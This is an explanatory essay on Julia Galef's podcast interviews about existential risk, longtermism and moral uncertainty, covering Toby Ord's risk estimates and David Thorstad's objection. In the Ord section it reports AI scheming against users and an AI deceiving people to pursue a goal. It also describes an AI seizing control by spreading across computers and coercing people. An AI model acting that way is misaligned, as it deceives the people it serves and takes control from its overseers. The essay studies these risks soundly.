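# Julia Galef's Rationally Speaking interviews on existential risk, longtermism and moral uncertainty

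## The podcast, its host and the ideas under discussion

Rationally Speaking is a podcast about reasoning, science and philosophy that ran from 2010 to 2021. The American writer Julia Galef hosted it throughout. Three of her guests came from Oxford and from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In episode 169 (2 October 2016), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed whether anyone can usefully influence the far future. In episode 181 (2 April 2017), the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is right, even when all the relevant facts are known. In episode 262 (10 December 2021), the philosopher Toby Ord discussed the risks to humanity's survival.

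### Galef and the show

Galef began the podcast with Massimo Pigliucci, a professor of philosophy. The New York City Skeptics, a group that promotes critical thinking and science education, sponsored it, and Benny Pollak produced it in his Greenwich Village studio, as Galef recounts in Rationally Speaking's *About the podcast*. Pigliucci left in 2015. In his last episode as co-host, taped live at a skeptics' conference, he and Galef discussed topics they had changed their minds about since the show began, according to the episode list in Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast*. After he left, Galef recorded and produced every episode herself. Two years later, a typical episode drew about 35,000 listeners, and an occasional one drew about 100,000.

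Those figures come from Galef's conversation with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (Wiblin, 2017) also covers how she came to ask the questions she asks. She had studied statistics, worked as a research assistant to social scientists and started a doctorate in economics, which she dropped after a year, partly because of what she had seen of research from the inside. One professor told her, without apparent embarrassment, about running small surveys in advance to learn which wording of a question would produce the desired result. She then spent about a year and a half working towards a career in architecture and urban design, but gave that up too. When she asked designers what evidence they had that a project worked, they seemed confused or put off. Scientists enjoyed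 the question, so she moved to science journalism.

In 2012 Galef left New York for Berkeley to help found the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Her co-founders were the mathematician Anna Salamon, the research scientist Andrew Critch and the educator Michael Smith. Wallace (2021), in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, places the centre in the early days of the rationalist movement, an internet community whose members try to rid themselves of cognitive biases and to think in probabilities. Galef was the centre's president until 2016.

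By the time she spoke to Wiblin, she had a part-time contract with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, for a project she had thought of herself. She picked questions that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree on and whose answers matter to anyone trying to improve the world, then brought the experts together over dinner with guests from technology, finance, government and the media. Her first example to Wiblin was whether superintelligent AI is on the horizon and, if it comes, how likely the outcome is to be good. Her other examples included San Francisco's housing crisis and mass incarceration.

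At these dinners she looked for what she calls cruxes. A crux is a belief that supports a larger opinion, so that someone who gave up the belief would also give up the opinion or hold it less firmly. If someone thinks it acceptable to eat animals because animals cannot suffer, and evidence of suffering would change their mind, the belief about suffering is a crux. Wiblin doubted that real disagreements work this way. He suggested that people's views come from many small experiences, none of them decisive alone. Galef agreed that a single crux shared by both sides is rare, and said she tended to find three or four beliefs that each contributed.

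Her example was a dinner conversation about technology companies' hold on people's attention. Another guest argued that effective altruists, by their own standards, ought to take the problem more seriously. One of Galef's cruxes was empirical. She was not convinced by the data linking the apps to depression and anxiety, though solid evidence would have worried her a good deal. Another crux was philosophical, because she was unwilling to say that an app harmed people who knew how it affected them and still chose not to limit their use. The guest thought the apps had already corrupted people's ability to choose. Galef did not claim to have settled that question, and when Wiblin asked whether she had solved the problem of expert disagreement in general, she said no.

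### The scout and the soldier

Galef published her book *The Scout Mindset* in April 2021. She defines scout mindset as the motivation to see things as they are, even when one wishes they were different. She contrasts it with soldier mindset, the motivation to defend one's beliefs against arguments and evidence that threaten them. In her view, everyone is partly a scout and partly a soldier, and the mixture varies with the day and the topic.

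Shortly after publication, Galef set out her case in Noahpinion's interview *Julia Galef*. She granted that soldier mindset has benefits, but said people overrate them because the comfort is immediate and the harm comes later. She added that there are usually other ways to get the same benefits. She also described a test for borrowed opinions, in which someone who agrees with a friend, or with a whole group, imagines the friend admitting to having only played devil's advocate. If the agreement would then disappear, it had little basis. Her example of a scout who could persuade people was Charles Darwin, who spent years on facts that fitted his theory badly, such as peacock feathers and sterile ants, and admitted in print where he could only guess at an explanation.

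Galef told Wiblin that she most likes to ask guests what counts as good evidence in their field and how confidently anyone can know the answer. She tries to get guests to think on the spot about what a claim implies or how well supported it is, rather than repeat answers they worked out long ago. This takes more effort with a guest whose outlook she largely shares than with an opponent, and she shared much of the outlook of the three guests from Oxford.

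### Her ties to effective altruism

Galef called MacAskill a good friend on air in April 2017. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to the movement, sponsored that episode. It had been advertising on the show for some months by the time of the Wiblin interview, and told Galef that a disproportionate share of the donations from its podcast advertising came through her show. She said this made her proud of her audience. When Wiblin suggested that she had taught her listeners well, she added that she might just have attracted the right ones, and that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

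Galef also moved in the same circles as her guests. EA Forum's *Julia Galef* lists her on a panel about forecasting with Cotton-Barratt at an effective altruism conference in 2016, the year she interviewed him, and on one about the movement in the media with MacAskill in 2017. Related guests on the podcast included GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky in 2011, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer in 2013, Anders Sandberg on humanity's long-term future in 2018 and the journalist Kelsey Piper in 2021. Galef influenced the movement too. *EA is three radical ideas I want to protect*, a post on the same forum, counts scout mindset among its three core ideas. Her publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Julia Galef*, also describes her as an adviser to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

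She still criticised the movement in public. In 2017, at one of its conferences, Wiblin asked her what mistakes effective altruists and rationalists might be making. She began by saying she was a fan of both communities. She admired their willingness to take a conclusion seriously even when it feels wrong, and thought the world needed much more of that.

Her first criticism concerned the same habit. She thought some effective altruists trusted explicit reasoning too much, especially frameworks such as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. When a conclusion felt suspicious or ethically shady, she wanted people to ask what they might be noticing, and perhaps to revise the framework. For example, a utilitarian who thinks breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it could simply break it, or could take their discomfort as a sign that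 the model is missing something. She recommended Paul Christiano's essay *Integrity for Consequentialists* as an example of such a revision. She said she had seen a little promise-breaking in the name of utilitarianism, and rather more people endorsing it as a rule. She suspected that effective altruists were on average more honest than other people. Wiblin had noticed little such promise-breaking, though he conceded that he chose his friends and colleagues for their trustworthiness.

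She was less sure of her other criticism, that the movement might be growing too fast. A political movement needs money and votes, which anyone can supply. A scientific community has to protect the quality of its discussions, so it must be choosier about whom it admits. She placed effective altruism somewhere between the two and left open how fast it should grow.

In September 2017, Wiblin also asked Galef what could change the direction of her career. She answered that she might drop what she was doing to work on a particular global catastrophic risk if she came to believe it was imminent and likely. She thought that better reasoning among influential people would help across many possible futures, though she admitted that the connection was very indirect.

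### Expected value, causes and the long run

Much of what Galef discussed with these guests depends on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. She relies on the idea herself, as she did in the Noahpinion interview when she responded to the claim that entrepreneurs must deceive themselves about their chances. She said that Jeff Bezos gave Amazon about a 30 percent chance of success and that Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX 10 percent each. They went ahead because success would be worth so much and failure was tolerable.

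The same arithmetic can count against a gamble that will probably turn out fine. MacAskill's example in episode 181 was a driver who is thinking of speeding round a blind corner. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the road is clear and the driver gains a little, worth 1 unit, and a 1 percent chance of hitting someone, worth −1,000,000. The expected value of speeding is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −9,999.01

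while driving normally is worth 0. The driver can be almost certain that nobody is there and should still slow down. The exact probability matters less than one might think. With these values, speeding only breaks even once the chance of hitting someone falls to about one in a million.

Four months after the MacAskill interview, Galef discussed with the philosopher Amanda Askell whether this reasoning still holds when the probabilities are tiny and nobody can measure them. According to Play Podcasts, they considered whether to round very small risks down to zero, and whether to allow for the chance that whoever is describing the risk is running a scam.

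Effective altruists apply expected value to whole problems as well as to single choices. In cause prioritisation, they compare problems to decide where extra money or work would do the most good. A foundation might ask, for example, whether its next million dollars would achieve more against malaria or against future pandemics. Some of the problems effective altruists compare are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be such a loss, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it.

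Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist might fund work against deadly engineered viruses partly for the sake of people who will be born ten thousand years from now. People who hold this view are often concerned about existential risk too, but a person can hold one without the other. Someone who isn't a longtermist can still have reason enough to want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive.

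### What the three guests came to discuss

Cotton-Barratt worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The episode description on Chartable opens with the question of what people can do now to affect whether humanity is still around in 1,000 years. It then raises an obvious difficulty, which is that people have a poor record of forecasting.

In MacAskill's episode, he and Galef talked about how to decide what to do when several moral theories each have some claim to be right. Their cases included eating meat and abortion. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, but Galef said in her introduction that the movement would not be the main topic because she had discussed it on earlier episodes.

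Ord published *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, in March 2020. His conversation with Galef came out 21 months later, so it was not part of the book's launch. According to the official description (Rationally Speaking, 2021), they discussed what had led him to take existential risk more seriously, which risks he considered underrated or overrated, and how to estimate their probability. The description mentions climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence.

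Covid-19 had spread across the world in the meantime. In February 2020, when several smart friends were already worried, Galef had thought the virus very unlikely to disrupt the world. She told Noahpinion that she had no good reason for her doubts, only a reflex assumption that things would go on as they always had, and that she probably could not have defended it if she had pressed herself.

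## Toby Ord on the risks to humanity, with AI ranked first

The assumption behind Galef's early doubts about Covid-19 is even easier to make about existential risk, since no existential catastrophe has ever happened. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls safeguarding humanity's future the defining challenge of our time. He estimates the probability of each of the main risks and ranks AI well above the rest.

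No transcript of Ord's conversation with Galef has turned up, but he answered much the same questions in the book and in two other interviews. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked him about the risks one by one. He then spoke to Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), released five months before Galef's episode.

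### Why Ord turned to existential risk

Ord's early work on the ethics of global health and poverty led him to create Giving What We Can, a society whose members had pledged more than $1 billion to effective charities by 2020. He told Greenberg that existential risk motivates him because of the length of the future at stake. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, and the Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions more.

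For most of human history, only natural events could have ended humanity. Nuclear weapons made it possible for people to do so themselves. Ord agrees with the astronomer Carl Sagan that humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom. Sagan called the result a time of perils. Ord guesses that existential risk was about 1 percent over the 20th century and is about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would last six more centuries on average.

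### The estimates

Ord set his figures apart from the book's scientific chapters because they are his own judgments. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the evidence in the book would not compel a reader to share those judgments. But he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only as "serious", a word that might mean one in a million or one in ten.

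| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
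| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| **All risks together** | **1 in 6** |

By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and a thousand times as dangerous as all natural risks combined. It accounts for more than half of the total existential risk.

Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent it, even if the deaths come later. For an asteroid, that would be the last day anyone could have launched a mission to deflect it. A climate disaster that unfolded over three centuries would count towards this century if the point of no return came before 2120.

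The total also allows for people responding to the danger. If the world went on mostly ignoring these risks, Ord would put the chance at about 1 in 3. He compares that to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects humanity to remove one of them because he thinks AI and biotechnology will probably produce near misses that nobody can ignore.

### What a long history can show

Ord's lowest figures have the best evidence behind them. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction in each of those centuries, the chance of lasting this long would have been

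0.99^2,000 ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 a century, the chance of surviving as long is about 82 percent. The record therefore counts strongly against any high level of natural risk, including risk from hazards that nobody has discovered yet. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 a century. He settles on 1 in 10,000, partly because species typically last about a million years.

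Greenberg objected that people can only find themselves in a place where their ancestors survived, so the record might make the universe look safer than it is. Ord agreed that the effect is real, but pointed to evidence that it doesn't distort. For instance, the Moon keeps its craters, so it would show a heavy bombardment even if no one could survive a single impact on Earth.

Astronomers also have direct evidence about asteroids. They have scanned almost the whole sky for those at least 10 kilometres across, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Ord put the remaining chance of such an impact at about 1 in 150 million. By his figures, supervolcanoes are about a hundred times as great a threat as asteroids, though asteroids are more famous.

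The argument applies less neatly to pandemics, because people have changed the conditions in which diseases spread. A traveller can now carry an infection to the other side of the world in a day, but people also have antibiotics and understand how infection works. Ord thinks these changes roughly cancel out for natural diseases.

Engineered pathogens could be deadlier than natural ones. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and it kills its hosts only to the extent that this helps it spread or doesn't hinder it. A weapons programme or a murderous cult could select for lethality. The number of people able to try is also growing. Ord told Greenberg that students were using CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, in science competitions two years after the world's leading experts developed it.

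### Where the figure for AI comes from

Ord reaches his estimate for AI in two steps. He asks how likely people are to build something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and then how likely humanity is to lose control of its future if they do. His answers to Wiblin and colleagues were 50 percent and 20 percent:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50 percent matched surveys of AI researchers and of the public at the time, and Ord's own reading of the field, which he had followed since his first degree, in computer science. The 20 percent is more of a judgment call. Humans decide what happens to orangutans and blackbirds because humans are more intelligent and better able to communicate and work together. A more capable system would take that advantage away. Ord added that the researchers trying to align AI with human values found it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

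The system could act without robots by spreading to millions of unsecured computers, then paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it. Ord pointed out that Hitler and Stalin each began as one person and came to control a large share of the world's military power by influencing others. The system could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, if people survived only to serve its goals. Ord doubts that it would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to.

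Arden Koehler, who was interviewing Ord with Wiblin, said that even a 5 or 20 percent chance seems like a strong claim for a disaster that nobody wants and that people would bring on themselves. Ord agreed, and said one would hope that nobody would switch on an AI system if the danger were clear enough. But he thought it unwise to rely on that hope, because the danger of nuclear weapons had been clear and governments built them partly for that reason. He was more worried that the arguments about AI would never become clear. Some developers would then put the risk at 50 percent and others at 2 percent, and those with the low estimates would go ahead.

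### Climate change and war between great powers

Ord changed his mind most about climate change while writing. He had expected to show that it could be terrible without threatening humanity's whole future, but this was harder than he thought. Research suggested that no amount of carbon dioxide could set off a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus. Scientists were less sure about a milder version that might still add 40°C.

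Even so, Ord finds it hard to see how 6 or 10 degrees of warming would cause human extinction. A collapse of civilisation is easier to imagine, but civilisation arose independently at least five times, so survivors would have a fair chance of rebuilding it. He also told Greenberg that people will probably be able to maintain a self-sustaining base on Mars within a century. If they can live there, they can presumably live on a badly damaged Earth.

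War between great powers does not appear in the table because Ord treats it as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely. If it were certain that no such war would happen this century, he would lower his estimate of total existential risk from about 16 percent to about 14.5 percent. On that rough guess, preventing war would remove more risk than eliminating every natural hazard.

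### How much the numbers can bear

Ord means these probabilities as credences, the degrees of belief that humanity ought to hold, given the best available evidence. They can't be read as frequencies, because humanity can lose its future only once. Someone who gives each of a hundred ordinary events a 10 percent chance can check those estimates by counting how many happen, but Ord's 1 in 10 can't be checked this way.

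Ord claims only that his estimates are the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. That margin looks too narrow for AI. In the 2020 interview, he treated anything between 5 and 95 percent as a reasonable chance of people losing control to a more intelligent system. Multiplying that range by the 50 percent chance he gives of building such a system produces a range of 2.5 to 47.5 percent, while a factor of three either way gives 3.3 to 30 percent. Ord had co-written a paper, *Probing the Improbable*, on allowing for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong.

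Ord also doesn't say whether his 1 in 10 figure covers all the AI dangers he discusses. He concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but in the same chapter he mentions that people might gradually hand over power to AI, or that someone might deliberately misuse a very powerful system.

Koehler asked why such weak evidence should move anyone far from a low starting estimate. Ord answered that demanding proof may be useful in science, where it guards against false positives, but is the wrong way to form beliefs. If typical experts gave even odds of AI overtaking humans, he saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humans would stay in charge. Koehler then asked whether this would make people worry most about whatever they knew least about. Ord agreed that ignorance alone was not enough reason to worry. He would be much less concerned without the comparison with human intelligence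 and the argument that an AI pursuing a goal would have reason to deceive people.

MacAskill has put this century's existential risk below 1 percent. Part of his reasoning is that humanity might last a million centuries, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if this one were the most important. Ord disputes the starting point. He argues that because extinction can happen only once, the chance that the decisive moment falls in a given period shrinks as history goes on.

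Ord suggests measuring history by the number of people who have lived. About 5 percent of them are alive now, so the present starts with roughly a 1 in 20 chance of being the most important time. He adds that MacAskill's reasoning would make extinction this century almost impossible before considering any evidence about weapons or viruses. This is a good objection to odds of one in a million, but it gives much less support to an estimate of 1 in 6.

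Others who have studied the question also give lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the same risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Ord's 10 percent covers more than extinction, so the figures are not strictly comparable. In *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that effective altruists exaggerate the chance of catastrophe from every source.

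The superforecasters' record is some evidence in favor of their estimates, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events. Ord said that an estimate of 2 percent for AI would not be very different from his own. He argued that it takes little evidence to change an estimate by a factor of five in such an uncertain field, and that people should do much the same things whether the risk is 2 percent or 10 percent.

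### Shulman's common-sense case

Whether Ord is right about that depends on what a small reduction in risk is worth. Rationally Speaking links to an 80,000 Hours interview that came up in the Ord episode, in which the researcher Carl Shulman makes the case in the terms of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Governments routinely set a money value on the lives that a safety measure would save. At $4 million a life, the death of all 330 million or so Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. Reducing the probability of that by 1 in 1,000 would be worth

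$1,300 trillion × 0.001 = $1.3 trillion

to the United States alone, without counting anyone abroad or any future generation.

The calculation still holds with estimates much lower than Ord's. If the chance of extinction from AI is 0.38 percent, as the median superforecaster thought, then halving it would be worth about $2.5 trillion. This argument doesn't require longtermism, or a Pascal's Wager in which a minuscule probability is multiplied by an enormous payoff. Ord also dislikes arguments like Pascal's. He told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists had too often talked about a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving a vast number of lives, when the destruction of everything people value is plainly bad.

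The case is strongest for catastrophes in the next few decades. If a catastrophe would come in the 2090s, most of the people it would kill have not been born, so leaving out future generations greatly reduces the calculated benefit of preventing it. Shulman also calculates the value of reducing the risk without showing that anyone knows how to reduce it at that price.

Ord said humanity spends less on reducing existential risk than on ice cream. When Greenberg asked how he would spend a large increase in funding, Ord said he didn't really know. He explained that people in the field were used to thinking on the margin, about the next million dollars, and had hardly considered what to do with a billion a year. He mainly suggested more research, and thought work on peace and security could absorb larger sums.

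### What Ord has revised

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk given four years after the book, Ord reviewed the four best-known risks. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had changed very much, but he did give the direction in which each had changed.

Climate risk was down. Emissions were well below the worst path scientists had modelled, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk had come from the extreme cases. Ord noted that lower emissions had made the world safer, while the narrower range only showed that it was already safer than people had thought.

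Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. Ord's estimate had been low partly because nobody knew of a way for war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

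The news on pandemics was mixed. Several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, while the previous record for any vaccine was ten years. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown virus early. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on pathogens continued much as before. He worried that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would help more people make biological weapons.

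AI had changed the most, and again Ord saw no clear overall rise or fall in the risk. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat any opponent but had no knowledge of human values. Language models were instead trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another and how others judge that treatment. He now thought it was harder to make AI care about ethics than to teach it about ethics. He also thought that these models were not agents by nature, so the scenario he had stressed in the book no longer applied directly. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another. He thought it was good news that governments had started to take the danger seriously.

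The point about agents mattered a good deal to his estimate. In 2020 he had said that he would worry much less about an AI that only answered questions, as long as nobody could or would turn it into an agent. By the time of *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, an interview from November 2025, he no longer had that reassurance. Developers had trained language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching a goal, and the models had begun to pursue goals and sometimes to scheme against the people using them. Ord said the existential risk from AI had gone from speculative to serious.

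## Owen Cotton-Barratt on whether anyone can aim at the far future

High estimates like Ord's are a reason to act only if action can lower the risk. Galef discussed this problem with Cotton-Barratt in October 2016, five years before she spoke with Ord. She wanted to know whether anyone alive now can deliberately improve the world thousands of years from now, and she doubted it for several reasons.

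### The limits of forecasting

Galef's first objection drew on the work of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the superforecasters. They are good at predicting events a few months away but not centuries away, and a plan to help people in the year 3000 seems to require predicting centuries ahead.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about the range in between in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise gave no advantage even at short range. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable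 chance of success, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of new technologies. Most old forecasts don't help either because, as Open Philanthropy points out, they are often too vague to score.

Galef's second objection applied to her own work, because nobody can measure how better reasoning affects the world in the long run. If a workshop helps an official think a little more clearly, the effects soon mix with those of everything else that happens to the official and the office.

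She also suggested that uncertainty might cancel the benefit of acting for distant people. Suppose a project could help a thousand times as many people in the far future as it would today, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having any effect by then. Then its expected value is no higher than that of helping people now. If it is as likely to harm those future people as to help them, its expected value for them is zero.

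### A plan that only has to work for thirty years

In his central argument, Cotton-Barratt replies that a plan to prevent an extinction event 30 years away is uncertain over those 30 years, but not over the 100,000 that follow. Nobody has to predict what people will do in those later years, or keep steering events once the danger has passed. The plan may well fail, but its chance of success doesn't shrink as the future it protects gets longer.

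That brings the forecasting problem down to roughly the longest range that Tetlock and colleagues tested. The problem remains, though, because predicting how a new technology might kill everyone is much harder than predicting a border. The argument also gives less support to work like Galef's, which isn't aimed at one event with a date. The benefits of better reasoning have to last, or at least reach the right people before the dangerous moment.

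Galef next objected that future people will probably be richer than we are. Economists often give this as a reason to count future benefits for less, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich, and on a common assumption the same sum would do them only a seventh as much good. This is a good reason not to save money for them while others are poor today, but it doesn't justify letting humanity go extinct, which would be a greater loss if future lives will be better than ours.

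Galef's last objection was that past progress came from people solving problems near at hand, and that she knew of no success from aiming at the far future. Someone who cares about people a thousand years from now might therefore do best to cure a disease or end a famine and let the benefits build up.

Cotton-Barratt replied by comparing poverty with extinction. If this generation fails to end poverty, the next will keep trying, so the long-run benefit is delayed rather than lost. Nobody can try again after extinction. The comparison is sound for humanity as a whole, but it leaves out the people who die poor in the meantime, whose loss is also permanent. Galef's historical point also has less force against efforts to prevent extinction than against other long-range plans, because before nuclear weapons people had little opportunity to succeed or fail at preventing it.

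### Where they agreed

Galef and Cotton-Barratt agreed that the question was whether a few more people should work on preventing extinction, not whether everyone should. Almost everyone who tries to improve the world works on problems near at hand, so a few could switch without stopping that kind of progress. By the end of the conversation, Galef largely agreed with him.

AI came up only near the end, when they named it alongside pandemics as something that might arrive within decades. They didn't rank the two, but Ord later put AI well ahead of everything else. Cotton-Barratt's argument requires only that there be some danger people can foresee and do something about, not that any particular one comes first.

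He is also wary of making the priority absolute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In a comment collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt calls it a heuristic that won't always be right. He would judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow.

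### Thorstad's objection

Even if the plan only has to work for 30 years, its value depends on what happens afterwards. David Thorstad builds an objection on this in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

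v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for r, that comes to 5v. If someone removed this century's risk entirely, humanity would be certain to get this century, worth v, and would then start the next with the same prospects as before, worth 5v. The total would rise from 5v to 6v, a gain of only one century's worth of value.

In this model, halving the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth the same as halving it from 2 percent to 1 percent. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundredth as much at 20 percent as at 0.2 percent. High estimates like Ord's therefore make work on existential risk less valuable, though they sound like the best reason to do it.

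In *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad explained the reasoning to Pierson and Gibert with a medical example. At 34, he would accept a gruelling treatment with an even chance of survival, because he would have a long life ahead if he survived. At 95, he might choose hospice care, since another danger would follow in a year or two. If humanity faces a 15 or 20 percent risk every century, he thinks it is more like the older patient and should do more for people who are alive now.

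This is a serious problem for the 100,000 years in Cotton-Barratt's example. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 a century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 10^79. For an even chance of surviving, the risk would have to average about 1 in 1,400 a century.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most of them don't raise the value of reducing risk by much. If value grows linearly from century to century, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century is worth half of v. If value stays constant, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v.

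The objection has less force against Shulman's cost-benefit case, which counts only people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for their sake alone. Saving one century of human life would also be very valuable. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, preventing malaria.

### If the danger passes

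The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay the same. In the interview, Cotton-Barratt described a dangerous middle period in humanity's history, which anticipates what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, existential risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives the period.

If this is the only dangerous century, with a risk of 1 in 6, and the risk afterwards is 0.1 percent a century, the future is worth about 833v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain of 167v instead of v. The table gives the gain for other cases, using Thorstad's formula and the same 1 in 6 risk for each dangerous century.

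| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17v | 167v | 1,667v |
| 10 | 4v | 33v | 324v |
| 20 | 1.5v | 6v | 53v |
| 50 | 1v | 1v | 1.2v |

The reply therefore works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. A long period of danger is nearly as bad as a permanent one, because humanity probably won't survive it.

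Thorstad doubts that both conditions hold. He told Pierson and Gibert that the risk would have to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within about 10 or 20 centuries, and then stay low. But people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, which they expect to keep getting more powerful, so they need a strong argument that the risk will fall anyway.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers three such arguments. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting one of them with the rest of the world would raise the stakes for whoever governs it at most twentyfold, which is far too little.

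The second argument is based on Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which rich societies spend more and more on safety because extra consumption does them less and less good. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available. But consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry Ord most come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

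The third argument relies on settling other planets, which would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But by Ord's estimates, those make up very little of the risk. Thorstad sees little reason to think that a small colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence. He also sees little reason why people who released an engineered virus on Earth couldn't get it to Mars.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most if Ord is right about AI. EA Forum's *time of perils* lists it among the reasons to expect safety later: AI aligned with human values could block threats from misaligned AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad declined to discuss this with Pierson and Gibert because nobody had made the case at length. The longest version he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two.

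That may be a fair standard for an academic, but it leaves a large gap in his objection. If much of this century's risk comes from building the first AI systems more capable than people, humanity may have to face that part of the risk only once. The danger from nuclear weapons, by contrast, lasts as long as the weapons do. Still, surviving one dangerous invention doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe, and an AI strong enough to enforce a treaty for billions of years could also keep a tyranny in place for that long.

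### When the model may be wrong

How much weight should a small chance of being wrong carry? The paper that Cotton-Barratt recommended is about this. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when scientists calculate the risk of a catastrophe, they give its probability on the assumption that their own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is

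P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

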